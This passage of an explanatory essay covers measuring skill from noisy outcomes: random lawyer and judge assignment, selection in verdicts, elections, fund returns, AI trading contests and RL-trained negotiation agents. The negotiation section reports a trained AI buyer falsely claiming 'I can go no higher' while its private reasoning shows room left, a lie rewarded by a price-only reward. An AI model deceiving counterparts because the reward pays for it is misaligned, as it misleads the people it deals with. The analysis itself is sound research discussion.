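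Six points matter a great deal to a defendant, but in both Las Vegas and Texas, which lawyer a defendant has accounts for less than 1% of the variation in whether the defendant is jailed or a charge dismissed. The rest comes from the evidence, the charge, the prosecutor, the judge and luck. By the sample-size formula used earlier, it would take about 3,400 charges per lawyer to tell one who is 2.4 points better than average from an average one, and the Texas lawyers had about 116 each.

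The lawyer may account for a larger share of the variation in sentence length. *Understanding High Skill Worker Productivity Using Random Case Assignment* (Abrams and Yoon, 2008) reports that adding the lawyer's identity to the facts about the case and defendant doubles the explained variation. But a few very long sentences can strongly affect this calculation. In the 2007 data, the average sentence was 7 months and the standard deviation was almost 22.

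### The conduct behind the better results

None of these studies can show what the better lawyers did that made them better. Only the assignment of lawyers to cases is random, and everything a lawyer does afterwards depends partly on the case itself.

Having a public defender in Philadelphia made a murder defendant 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty, but didn't change the chance of being found guilty of at least one charge. Anderson and Heaton interpret this as defenders persuading clients to admit lesser charges to avoid a murder conviction. They couldn't test this by comparing pleas with trials, because lawyers, clients and prosecutors choose which cases go to trial. They note that defenders could have achieved shorter sentences even if they were worse at both bargaining and trials, by being better at deciding which cases to take to trial.

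A policy that learned from the Philadelphia data to recommend more guilty pleas might therefore have learned the wrong lesson. In Las Vegas, clients whose lawyers had ten more years of experience got sentences about 17% shorter and were 3.7 percentage points less likely to plead guilty to the original charge. Male lawyers' clients were 3 percentage points more likely to plead guilty to the original charge than female lawyers' clients, with no detectable difference in sentences. Whether a guilty plea helps the client probably depends on the charge admitted, the case, and what the client gets in return.

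Anderson and Heaton's interviews suggest that the defenders' better preparation explains the Philadelphia results. The defenders put two lawyers on every case, with investigators when needed. An appointed lawyer got a flat fee for preparation, $1,333 if the case ended before trial and $2,000 if it went to trial, plus up to $400 for each day in court. Five days of trial could pay as much as all the preparation. But defendants assigned to the defenders got lawyers who had salaries, colleagues, investigators and independence from judges all at once, so the results can't show how much each of these contributed.

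Credentials don't explain much either. In Texas, the lawyer's race, experience and law school together accounted for only 8% of the differences in measured quality, and the better lawyers had slightly less experience and were less likely to have attended a top-20 law school. In Las Vegas, by contrast, experience helped and law school made no detectable difference. One office hired the Las Vegas defenders, while the Texas lawyers volunteered for a list. Experienced lawyers who still want court appointments may be those who have attracted few paying clients.

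Mikdash and colleagues came closest to examining lawyers' conduct when they asked why the best tenth of lawyers helped Black defendants more than white ones. They found no sign that these lawyers filed extra motions for Black clients or took more of their cases to trial, though the estimates for motions were imprecise. The advantage appeared in dismissals before trial and in charges that are hard to prove, which suggests skill in dealing with prosecutors, but the court files don't record conversations between the two sides. They also found that lawyers who did especially well for Black defendants were little better than average for white ones. Noise in the estimates would also weaken the link between a lawyer's results for the two groups, but the finding is a reason to be wary of treating a lawyer's skill as a single number.

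### Judges as the lottery

Random assignment can also isolate the effect of the judge. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* compares the process to a drug trial in which the treatments are judges. If a court assigns its asylum cases at random, each judge with enough cases gets an equivalent mix, so differences in the strength of the cases can't explain large gaps between judges in the same court. The gap between the two San Francisco judges described earlier is therefore evidence about the judges. The comparison depends on the assignment being random, so it would fail if a court gave some judges a special caseload.

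*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) made these gaps widely known. It argues that the most important moment in many asylum cases is when a clerk assigns the official who will decide. *Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience* (Pickens, 2019) charts the study's figures, which show that female judges granted asylum 54% of the time and male judges 37%. Judges who had worked for non-governmental organisations granted it more often, and former government employees less often. Between 2018 and 2023, judges nationwide approved 35% of applications, while one in Minnesota approved 11%, according to the Star Tribune.

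These national comparisons are weaker evidence than the gaps within one court, because cases are not randomly assigned across the country. TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* reports that applicants from China succeed in more than 65% of cases and applicants from Mexico in only 15%. A judge in a court with many Chinese applicants will look generous for that reason alone, and some of the difference between male and female judges could arise the same way if they tend to sit in different courts.

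Economists use differences between judges to study the effects of their decisions. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025) explain the method with patents in *Leniency Designs*. Firms that win patents may later invent more because they were already better firms, so comparing winners with losers can exaggerate a patent's effect. Suppose the patent office randomly assigns applications to a lenient examiner, who grants 70%, or a tough one, who grants 50%. If firms that drew the lenient examiner later file 0.4 more applications on average, each extra patent led to 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 more applications. This is the same division as in the Philadelphia study, with the examiner in place of the rota.

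The method needs four assumptions. Assignment must be random, at least among the examiners who could have received the application at the time. The examiners must differ in leniency. They must also affect the firm's future only through the decision, which would be false if lenient examiners also gave useful advice. The last assumption, *monotonicity*, is that examiners differ only in how strong an application must be for them to approve it. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) illustrates it with criminal courts, where a more lenient judge must release every defendant whom a stricter judge would release.

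Critics mostly attack the monotonicity assumption, because judges differ in more than severity. One patent examiner may care most about novelty and another about usefulness. Decision-makers also differ in skill. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a study of radiologists in which skill explained about 40% of the variation in how readily they made a diagnosis.

When judges disagree about which cases to grant, this method can make helpful grants look harmful. Suppose that out of every 100 cases, judge A would grant 60 and judge B 50. If 30 of A's grants are cases that B would refuse, and 20 of B's are cases that A would refuse, the two disagree about half of all cases, although their grant rates are only 10 points apart. Now suppose a grant is worth 1 to each of A's 30 applicants and 2 to each of B's 20. A's applicants gain 30 in total and B's gain 40. The method divides the difference in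 gains by the difference in the number of grants, which gives (30 − 40) / 10 = −1, a negative estimate even though every grant helps the applicant.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues answer that the method still gives a sensible average when judges disagree somewhat, provided that, for every case, the judges who would grant it are more lenient on average than those who would refuse it. The best direct evidence comes from courts where several judges hear the same case. Sigstad's 2026 study of such panels found that judges often violate strict monotonicity, but too mildly to bias the results much. This is reassuring for estimates that average over many judges, but it doesn't mean that any two judges want the same thing from a brief.

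### Reading a verdict as a score

The objection to leniency designs also applies to judge-specific baselines in training. Subtracting a judge's usual grant rate from the result corrects for the judge's severity but not for what persuades the judge. Suppose one judge grants half of all motions because of careful statutory argument and another grants half because of sympathetic facts. The baseline is 0.5 for both, and a policy trained with only one of them still learns to suit that judge's preferences. Drawing judges at random from a large group averages out differences in both preferences and severity.

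The trainer should also exclude the case being scored from the judge's baseline. Including it shrinks the credit by 1/n for a judge with n cases, so the credit would be half what it should be for a judge with two cases and 99% of what it should be for a judge with 100. The same mistake is worse in leniency designs, where it brings back part of the bias that random assignment was meant to remove when there are many judges with few cases each.

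Old case files can mislead a model trained on them even if the court assigned judges and lawyers perfectly at random. If lawyers settle on a guilty plea when the evidence is strong, pleas will be correlated with convictions however the lawyers were assigned. To learn the effect of an action, the action itself has to be chosen at random. A language model can do this because it samples its words at random. Given the same file, only the sampling determines whether it opens with the precedent or the facts, so the merits of the case can't create a false link between the opening and the verdict. Confounding is therefore mainly a danger when a model learns from other people's cases, but it returns if a supervising lawyer reads the model's drafts and files the confident ones in the strong cases.

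If an assignment wasn't random, the trainer needs a record of who made it and why. The record should keep the original assignment even if the case was later reassigned, because the Philadelphia results depended on knowing it. It should also name the judge, the court and the date, because random assignment balances cases only among the people who could have been assigned them at the time. In Las Vegas, Abrams and Yoon estimated that ten years of a lawyer's experience lowered the chance of incarceration by 1.2 percentage points before they accounted for the judge and by 1.7 points afterwards.

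These studies help least with accounting for the opponent. Every defendant faced a government prosecutor, and random assignment gives each defense lawyer a similar mix of prosecutors unless the prosecution responds to who the defense lawyer is. In a civil dispute, both parties hire their own lawyers, often with the other side's choice in mind. Anyone training an AI on civil verdicts therefore has to record the opposing counsel and estimate their strength.

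An official policy of random assignment doesn't guarantee that assignments are random either. Iyengar tested whether a defendant's race, sex, age, citizenship, marital status or offence predicted which kind of lawyer the court assigned. She ran the test separately for each of 338 combinations of federal district and year. If every court had followed its own rules, about 17 would have failed by chance. Roughly 113 failed, and she dropped them. Some of those she kept may have passed only because they had too few cases for the test to detect a problem. *Manipulating Random Assignment* found that the lottery for bankruptcy trustees, who audit debtors' finances, was failing in Chicago and New York, two of the three large jurisdictions it examined. The evidence there suggests that lawyers had learned to time their filings.

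## What records of cases, elections and funds show without random assignment

Few courts assign lawyers at random, and nobody assigns candidates to districts or fund managers to markets that way. A developer who wants to train a model on real results will mostly find records of contests that people chose to enter, often after assessing their opponents. Those choices affect both which results exist and who won.

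### Which disputes reach a verdict

Most legal disputes never produce a verdict. In 1984, George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that those that do are a misleading sample of all disputes. Klerman and Lee set out the argument and review four decades of tests in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*.

The model places each dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. In a negligence case, for example, a more careless defendant is further to the right. The plaintiff wins any case to the right of the standard and loses any case to the left. Neither side knows exactly where the case lies, so each estimates its position with some error and works out the probability that the plaintiff will win. They go to trial only if

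$$P_p-P_d>\frac{C-S}{J}$$

Here P_p is the plaintiff's estimate of that probability and P_d is the defendant's. C is the total cost of a trial to both sides, S is the total cost of settling, and J is the damages at stake. If a trial costs $30,000, a settlement costs $10,000 and the damages are $100,000, the parties go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate exceeds the defendant's by more than 20 percentage points.

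A gap that large is likely only in a close case. Suppose the plaintiff places the case exactly on the standard and the defendant places it one standard deviation to the left. Their estimates are 50% and 16%, so they go to trial. Now suppose the plaintiff places it two standard deviations to the left and the defendant three. They disagree about the facts by the same amount, but their estimates are about 2% and 0.1%, so they settle. As both sides become better at judging cases, only cases very near the standard go to trial. About half fall on each side, so plaintiffs win about 50%, whatever the law is.

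The same process can hide a lawyer's skill. Suppose a plaintiffs' lawyer has 100 disputes, of which 40 are strong (a 90% chance of winning), 20 are close (50%) and 40 are weak (10%). If all of them went to trial, the lawyer would win 50. A better lawyer who turned 20 of the weak cases into close ones and the original 20 close ones into strong ones would win 66. But if only close cases go to trial, each lawyer tries 20 cases and wins 10. The better lawyer's clients benefit through larger settlements, which don't appear in a record of verdicts.

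### The evidence on selection and on the 50% rule

The 50% prediction requires equal stakes. A doctor who fears for their reputation may have more to lose than the patient has to gain, and will settle all but the claims they are most likely to defeat, so patients will win fewer than half of the trials. The model also assumes that both sides make unbiased errors of the same size, and that they always settle when a deal would leave both better off. Even then, the win rate approaches 50% only as the errors and the number of trials shrink to zero.

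Priest and Klein thought nearly all American cases settled, because only about 1% went to trial. But judges also end many cases without a trial by ruling on motions. Klerman and Lee estimate that around two-thirds of cases settle in the United States, while the rate elsewhere is often 20% or lower.

Other models drop the assumption that both sides are equally well informed. In one such model, the defendant knows whether they were careless, and the plaintiff makes a take-it-or-leave-it settlement offer. Careless defendants tend to accept it and careful ones to go to trial, so plaintiffs win less often at trial than they would if every case were tried. Steven Shavell proved in 1996 that any win rate is possible in a model of this kind.

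There is good evidence that tried cases differ from settled ones, but whether they are stronger or weaker varies. David Studdert and Michelle Mello had experts review the files of medical malpractice claims. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of the claims that involved no error, so the stronger claims tended to settle. Klerman found that weaker cases tended to settle in thirteenth-century private prosecutions. For a time, judges took jury verdicts even in cases that the parties had settled, and juries convicted 37% of those defendants, compared with 82% of the defendants in unsettled cases. A study of contingent-fee cases in New York City found almost no difference between the value of settlements and the expected value of trials. Someone training an AI on trial outcomes therefore can't apply one standard correction for the settled cases missing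 from the data.

Nearly all studies find win rates other than 50%. The best evidence for the prediction comes from *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (Waldfogel, 1995), which compared types of cases and judges. Win rates were close to 50% where about 10% of cases went to trial, and often far from 50% where trials were common, as the model predicts. *Toward a taxonomy of disputes* (Siegelman and Waldfogel, 1999) found that the full model fitted four of six types of case.

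Verdicts probably reflect more than the parties' relative stakes. Selection is only partial in real courts, so verdicts should still reflect skill to some extent. How much they do depends on which cases the other side chose to settle.

Some litigants also lose on purpose. Dutz, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation*, model a lower court that decides each new case the way a higher court decided the most similar earlier one. A litigator who wants the lower court to rule against plaintiffs can benefit from bringing a plaintiff's case that is certain to fail, because the defeat becomes a precedent. A reward based on the case's outcome would count it as a loss even when it served the litigator's goal.

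### How far a lawsuit's record predicts its result

A trainer who could forecast each result from the case file could use the forecast as the baseline. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurate such forecasts can be, using 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states, with 835,190 filings and orders. The researchers trained a statistical model on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest. At each document, the model used only the record up to that point to estimate the chances of a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss and a settlement.

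The model's forecasts were right for 61% of documents. Always guessing settlement, the most common outcome in the test cases, would have been right for 45%. When the model put the probability of a plaintiff win above 90%, it was right 97% of the time, and for losses, 95%. But it gave probabilities that high for only about one document in twenty.

The outcomes of similar earlier cases were the most useful information. The past records of the judge and the law firms added comparatively little. A simpler model, given only basic facts such as the area of law, the type of parties and the stage of the case, was right for 58% of documents. In the hardest cases, the extra information didn't improve accuracy.

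This is consistent with the evidence from random assignment, such as Anderson and Heaton's finding that public defenders greatly reduced life sentences. A lawyer can change clients' outcomes even if knowing who the lawyer is doesn't make forecasts more accurate. In the Texas study, a lawyer one standard deviation above average raised the chance of dismissal from about 53% to 55%, or about two more dismissals per hundred clients. Dismissal is more likely than not with either lawyer, so learning the lawyer's name doesn't change a forecaster's prediction.

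The record also contains much of the lawyer's work. A good lawyer pleads the right facts, which the model then treats as facts of the case. Lera and colleagues accept that this may explain why the identity of judges and firms added so little. A forecast made late in a case reflects the lawyer's earlier filings, so a trainer who subtracts it from the outcome would remove the credit for them. The baseline should be a forecast made just before the action being judged.

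The study also casts some doubt on the idea that clear cases settle. Only about a quarter of the most predictable documents came from cases that settled, compared with more than half at low to intermediate uncertainty and about a third at the highest. This is partly because of how the researchers measured uncertainty, since nearly certain forecasts are usually of a win or a loss rather than a settlement. They also counted a settlement as a plaintiff loss if the court recorded it only as a dismissal. But they suggest that many clear cases end without a real contest, for example because the defendant never responds. A policy trained on all judgments would be rewarded as much for winning an uncontested case as for winning a contested one.

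### Ranking lawyers by the opponents they beat

*Data-Driven Law Firm Rankings to Reduce Information Asymmetry in Legal Disputes* (Mojon, Mahari and Lera, 2024) applied a version of the Bradley–Terry model to 60,540 federal civil cases. This version includes a score for each firm and, for each type of case, the defendant's advantage and how often the favoured firm wins. Most of the 54,541 firms appeared too rarely to rank, so the researchers scored only 2,064.

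The scores had essentially no correlation with three well-known commercial rankings based on reputation, size or revenue. They predicted later cases slightly better than those rankings did. Defendants won 83% of the time, and the researchers therefore balanced the test cases so that always guessing the defendant would be right only half the time. On these cases, the scores predicted the winner nearly 60% of the time, compared with less than 53% for the best of the three rankings.

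A firm's high score may still reflect strong cases instead of skill. Mojon and colleagues believe that clients rarely save their hardest cases for the best firms, but they have no data on this. Two of them also worked on the 2026 forecasting study, where firms' past win rates added little to the predictions once the model had information about the case. This suggests that the ranking partly measures which cases a firm attracts. The comparison is inexact because the later study didn't adjust those win rates for the strength of opponents.

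If two firms have equal scores, the model gives the defendant about a 78% chance of winning a civil rights case but only 58% in a tort case (a claim for injury or other harm). Yet defendants won about 85% of both kinds. This may be because firms specialising in tort defence rarely represent plaintiffs, which makes their skill hard to separate from the defendant's advantage. The data also exclude settlements. And a case with several firms on each side counts once for every pairing, so there are fewer independent results than pairings.

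Boniol, El Hamdani and colleagues (2020), in *Performance in the Courtroom*, ranked individual lawyers in French appeal courts. One ranking uses PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, to give lawyers more credit for beating opponents who have themselves beaten strong opponents. Because courts rejected about 90% of appeals, the ranking also gives more weight to a win for the side that appealed. One lawyer had a better win/loss ratio than another but a lower PageRank, because most of the first lawyer's wins came from defending judgments that courts usually uphold.

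After Boniol and colleagues removed lawyers with only one case, 1,247 remained. They had an average of 3.5 recorded opponents each, too few to estimate skill precisely. The ranking also doesn't account for the difficulty of each case, which the researchers planned to add later.

### Candidates and the districts they run in

Elections offer a better baseline than lawsuits because the same district votes repeatedly. Analysts usually start with the district's vote for president, adjust for the national swing since then, and treat the difference between a candidate's result and this baseline as the candidate's own performance.

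Suppose a party's presidential candidate won 45% in a district, and the party has since gained 1 point nationally. The baseline for its congressional candidate is then 46%. A candidate who gets 49% loses the election but beats the baseline by 3 points. In a district where the baseline is 60%, a candidate who gets 57% wins but falls 3 points short. Training on wins would reward the second campaign and penalise the first.

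The surplus still depends on more than the candidate. It compares two people, so a scandal on the other side looks the same as a good campaign. Able politicians may also wait to run until a year when their party is doing well or the incumbent is weak. Analysts can adjust for incumbency and spending, but a candidate may raise a lot of money because they are good at politics, and the adjustment removes that skill from the measure.

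A candidate also runs in too few elections to average out the noise. Suppose a candidate is truly worth 2 points, and opponents, events and chance together move the result by a standard deviation of 4 points. The average surplus would take about 16 elections to reach twice its standard error, or 32 years at one election every two years.

### How many votes a campaign can move

Experiments can isolate one part of a campaign's conduct, because campaigns can choose at random which voters to contact. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 such studies of mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising. They measured how far each contact changed support for the candidate or cause:

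| Type of election and timing of contact | Average effect, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

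On the first estimate, contacting 100,000 voters shortly before a general election would gain about 130 votes, or 550 at the top of the interval. Kalla and Broockman then ran nine studies of their own with an organisation that canvasses door to door, and the average effect was again zero. They explain this by saying that party labels settle most people's choice in a general election, and that by the last weeks voters have already heard the campaigns' messages. Primaries and ballot measures have no such labels. The evidence for an effect is much stronger for ballot measures than for primaries, where the interval includes zero.

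There were exceptions. The canvassing organisation ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to find out which voters it could persuade, then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling, experience and intuition.

These results cover only contact and advertising. A candidate's character, positions and overall message may matter much more, and campaigns can also raise turnout. But a language model that writes leaflets or canvassing scripts works on the part of the campaign that these experiments tested. If it were trained on who won the general election, almost all of its reward would depend on things it didn't affect.

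Later studies found small effects that vary with the setting. *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small* (Broockman and Kalla, 2023) tested 291 messages on more than 113,000 people during the 2020 presidential election. Messages worked better when they contained more information and concerned a candidate people knew less about. *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2020) argues that large persuasive effects are very unlikely in real elections. But Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2021) found that television advertising's small effect per person can add up to enough votes to matter in a close race.

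Tappin, Slezak and colleagues, in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed tests of 617 advertisements that 51 campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020. The advertisements came from Democratic and other left-leaning groups, and over 500,000 people took part in the tests. Measured immediately after viewing, the average advertisement's effect on vote choice in races below presidential level was 2.3 points in 2018 and 1.2 points in 2020. In the 2020 presidential race it was 0.8 points. The effects would probably be much smaller by election day.

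The best advertisements were noticeably better than the average, but no general rule identified them. Features that were associated with success in 2018 were not in 2020, so a policy trained on old campaigns could learn a style that no longer works. Testing new advertisements avoids this problem but requires many people. In the presidential race, the true effects of advertisements had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. A simple comparison of vote shares would need about 435,000 people in each group to detect a difference that small between two advertisements, although asking people beforehand how they plan to vote reduces the number.

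### How long a fund needs to show skill

Investment returns arrive every day and everyone can agree on them, so they look like a better reward than verdicts or elections. The problem is the size of the noise. Suppose a fund beats its benchmark by a true average of α a year, and the gap between their returns varies with a standard deviation of σ, called the *tracking error*. After T years, the expected *t-statistic*, which is the average gap divided by its standard error, is

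$$t=\frac{\alpha\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}\qquad\text{so}\qquad T=\left(\frac{t\,\sigma}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

Researchers usually want a t-statistic of about 2. A fund with an edge of 2% and a tracking error of 6% would be expected to reach that after (2 × 6 / 2)² = 36 years, but luck would leave its actual t-statistic below 2 about half the time. An 80% chance of reaching 2, the standard used earlier for legal briefs, takes about 71 years.

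Looking at many funds at once creates the opposite problem, because some will look skilled by luck. Among 3,000 funds with no skill, nearly 70 would have a t-statistic above 2, and those are the funds that advertise their records.

Eugene Fama and Kenneth French tried to separate luck from skill in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (2010), using US share funds from 1984 to 2006. They subtracted each fund's estimated edge from its returns to create an artificial history in which no manager had skill. They drew months at random from that history to simulate 10,000 sets of results, and compared the spread with that of the real results. After costs, few funds did well enough to suggest that their managers had the skill to cover what they charged. Before costs, the real results had more extreme winners and losers than luck alone produced, so some managers were truly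 better or worse than the benchmark.

Fund managers differed little in skill. Fama and French estimated that managers' true edges over the benchmark, before costs, had a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year. With a tracking error of 6%, a manager with an edge of that size would need about 92 years to reach a t-statistic of 2.

### Why a skilled manager's returns can look ordinary

In *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004), Jonathan Berk and Richard Green gave another reason for the lack of visible skill. In their model, managers differ in skill, but each finds it harder to beat the market as the fund grows, because large trades move prices and good ideas run out. Investors watch past returns and move their money to the managers who seem best.

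Suppose one manager can beat the market by 5% a year with a very small fund and another by 3%. Both charge 1% a year, and each extra billion dollars reduces the return by one percentage point. Investors keep adding money to the first fund until it reaches $4 billion, and to the second until it reaches $2 billion. At those sizes, both funds beat the market by 1% before fees and match it after fees. The better manager earns $40 million a year in fees and the other earns $20 million, but their investors get the same return.

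This resembles the effect of settlement on verdicts, in that other people notice the skill and respond to it, and their response removes it from the recorded result. In the model, a trainer who rewarded returns after fees would score both managers at zero, although the amount of money each manages would distinguish them. But investors in the model judge managers correctly on average. Fama and French found that funds as a group trailed their benchmarks after costs, which is evidence that real investors put too much into them.

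An AI trading policy would face a similar limit if it succeeded. A strategy that works in a $10,000 account may stop working with $1 billion, or when thousands of copies of the model try to make the same trade.

### Live trading contests between AI models

In October 2025, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives in a public contest called Alpha Arena. After about 17 days, Qwen3 Max was up about 22% and a DeepSeek model about 5%. The other four were down about 30% to 63%, with GPT-5 losing the most. News reports presented the result as a ranking of the models' trading ability.

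The formula for funds shows how large an edge a model would need for its expected t-statistic to reach 2:

| Length of contest | Annual edge needed, as a multiple of annual tracking error |
|---|---|
| 17 days | 9.3 |
| 50 days | 5.4 |
| 1 year | 2.0 |
| 36 years | 0.33 |

The last row shows the fund with a 2% edge and a 6% tracking error. Even a contest lasting all of 2026 would require an edge six times as large relative to its noise.

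Trading with borrowed money made Alpha Arena's results noisier. Suppose an account uses five times leverage to hold a coin with annual volatility of 50%. Over 17 days, the standard deviation of its return is about 54%, so luck alone could easily produce a gain of 22%. If six accounts like this had no skill and traded independently, the gap between the best and the worst would average about 137 percentage points. At half the leverage, it would average about 68 points. The actual gap was about 85 points, which can't establish that the best model traded better than the worst.

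*LiveTradeBench* (2025) had 21 language models trade for 50 days and found that models with high scores in a popular chatbot ranking didn't necessarily trade better. That may be true, but a 50-day record is too short to show a moderate relationship between chatbot scores and trading skill. Even if all 21 models were equally good, testing each one with a 5% false alarm rate would pick out about one of them on average.

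Running 100 copies of each model over the same weeks would average out the random choices each copy makes, but not the effect of the market, because copies that all bet on rising prices would be right or wrong together. Replaying past years would test the models in more market conditions, but a model may have learned from its training text which prices rose.

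## Training against simulated opponents in negotiation

A simulator can restart the same negotiation, with the same product and counterparty, as often as the trainer likes. This avoids the settlements, self-selection and shortage of results that make real records hard to learn from. But the trainer has to choose who plays the other side, and what the policy learns depends on that choice.

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B, an open language model with 30 billion parameters, to buy products cheaply. They took the products from 930 Amazon listings and kept 128 of these for testing. The buyer had a secret budget, the seller had a secret cost, and they had six rounds to agree. In each round, each side wrote private reasoning, a message to the other side, and a formal move such as an offer,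 an acceptance or an exit.

### A reward made from the price

If the two sides agree, the buyer's reward is

$$R=\frac{B-P}{|B-C|}$$

where B is the budget, P is the price and C is the seller's cost. A buyer who gets the item at cost earns 1, and one who pays the whole budget earns 0. One of the test products is a cologne with a list price of $70, a budget of $56 and a cost of $23.24. The trained buyer paid $30 and earned (56 − 30) / (56 − 23.24) = 0.79. Before training, the same model paid the full $56 and earned nothing.

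The buyer also earns 0 if talks end without a deal. If it offers more than its budget or breaks the required format, the talks stop and it earns −1. When the seller's cost is higher than the budget, any deal would put the buyer over budget and earn it a negative reward, so its best option is to walk away.

In the cologne talks, the trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25, and then offered $30 and said, "I can go no higher." This was false, since it had just noted in its private reasoning that $35 was within budget. The seller had also bluffed by claiming it couldn't go below $30. The reward depends only on the price, so the buyer is rewarded for its false statement too.

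No real buyer could calculate this reward, because it uses the seller's private cost. The same $30 deal would score 0.96 if the cologne had cost the seller $29, and 0.51 if it had cost $5. A real buyer would know only that the price was $26 under budget. Not knowing the cost matters less when the trainer can repeat a negotiation. Liu, Chen and colleagues used GRPO with eight attempts at each product. All eight share the same budget and cost, so the cost cancels out in the standard GRPO formula, except that it still affects the size of the other rewards relative to the fixed −1 penalty. A trainer working from real deals would need an estimate of each seller's cost.

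### Four phases against one seller

The seller was another copy of Qwen3-30B, and its parameters stayed fixed. Software blocked any sale below the seller's cost, so the buyer couldn't profit if the seller mistakenly accepted such a price. Training ran for 60 steps of 512 negotiations each, or about 31,000 in all.

In the first 12 steps, the buyer learned to open far below its budget. Between steps 12 and 20, it opened so low that the seller kept walking away, and the share of talks ending in a deal fell to its lowest point. The average reward stopped rising because failed talks earned zero, which offset a few very good prices. From step 20 to step 30, the buyer raised its opening offers slightly, and the share of talks ending in a deal recovered. After that it lowered its opening offers again, but this time about 90% of talks still ended in a deal.

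Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute the last phase to better persuasion. That is plausible, but they didn't test the buyer's messages separately from its prices. The buyer may have learned which phrases and which sequences of offers make this particular seller give in. Sending the seller the same offers with plain messages would help settle the question.

### One buyer, five sellers

The researchers then tested the buyer against other sellers. One was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which the buyer had never met in training. The others were the training seller with an added instruction to beg, to insult the buyer, or to refuse almost every offer. GPT-5.4 was also the best of the untrained models as a buyer:

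| Seller | Reward, trained buyer | Reward, same model before training | Reward, GPT-5.4 as buyer | Deals, trained buyer | Deals, GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 92% | 92% |
| Begging | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.38 | 77% | 89% |
| Insulting | 0.50 | −0.16 | 0.23 | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.18 | 75% | 91% |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | −0.37 | 0.03 | 40% | 7% |

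(These are the detailed results. The paper's summary table gives GPT-5.4 lower rewards against the insulting and unyielding sellers, at 0.13 and about zero.)

The same policy, buying the same products, earned between 0.12 and 0.77 depending on the seller. That range is wider than the gap between the trained buyer and GPT-5.4 against any one seller. The trained buyer earned 0.41 from the GPT-5.4 seller, and the GPT-5.4 buyer earned 0.40 from the training seller. On those two scores alone, the buyers look equally good, but the trained buyer did better against every seller. Lawyers' raw win rates are misleading in the same way when their opponents differ in strength.

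The training clearly transferred to new sellers, but some of what transferred was simply staying within budget. Before training, the model offered more than its budget in 32% of its talks with the GPT-5.4 seller, scoring −1 each time. Ending these offers accounts for almost half of the improvement from −0.27 to 0.41, and for nearly three-quarters of the improvement against the unyielding seller. A line of ordinary code that blocked offers above the budget could have prevented those losses without any training.

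The trained buyer also failed to reach a deal with the GPT-5.4 seller more often than the GPT-5.4 buyer did. The reward does not penalize failed talks, which suits a buyer who can go to another shop much better than one who needs the item.

### How a policy comes to exploit its partner

Suppose a buyer can bluff by calling an offer final. If the seller gives in, the buyer earns 0.8. Otherwise the talks fail and the buyer earns nothing. The seller used in training gives in 80% of the time, so the bluff earns an average of 0.64 in training. Other sellers give in only 20% of the time, so it earns an average of 0.16 against them. Conceding gradually earns 0.5 against every seller. Training on results against the first seller therefore favours the bluff, even though conceding gradually earns more against the others.

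Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, give a formula for this loss:

$$J_{\text{train}}-J_{\text{new}}=\text{Cov}(R,\,1-w)$$

The left side is the drop in average reward when new partners replace the training partner. The ratio w is a conversation's probability with the new partners divided by its probability with the training partner. In the example, conversations in which the seller gives in are a quarter as likely with the new sellers (w = 0.25), and failures are four times as likely (w = 4). The covariance is 0.48, equal to the drop from 0.64 to 0.16. The loss is large when the policy earns most of its reward in conversations that rarely happen with other partners.

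Wang and colleagues measured such losses in Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players divide books, hats and balls that they value differently. If they can't agree, both get nothing. Mike Lewis and colleagues introduced the game in 2017 and trained a neural network to play it, first by having it imitate human dialogues and then with reinforcement learning.

Two of the new policies, based on the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen-3.5-9B, each trained with one fixed partner. Another pair trained together, with both sides learning at once. The table shows how often each reached an agreement in 1,000 test games, with the last row averaged over the pair:

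| Trained with | Training partner | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Qwen-3.5-9B | 90% | 60% | 79% | 56% |
| Fixed DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86% | 86% (training partner) | 88% | 46% |
| A partner that was also learning | 97% | 96% | 94% | 71% |

The policy trained with a fixed Qwen did much worse with DeepSeek, as the theory predicts. But the policy trained with DeepSeek did no worse with GLM-5.2, which it had never seen. A policy can evidently learn general skills from a fixed partner, perhaps if that partner is strong. Wang and colleagues also treat the poor results with copies as a sign of exploitation, but these are harder to interpret, since two hard bargainers may fail to agree even if each does well with everyone else.

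In agreements with GLM-5.2, one member of the pair that trained together kept about the same share of the available value as the policy trained with DeepSeek, and the other kept more. The pair therefore didn't get its extra agreements by giving more away.

### A fixed opponent, a population or self-play

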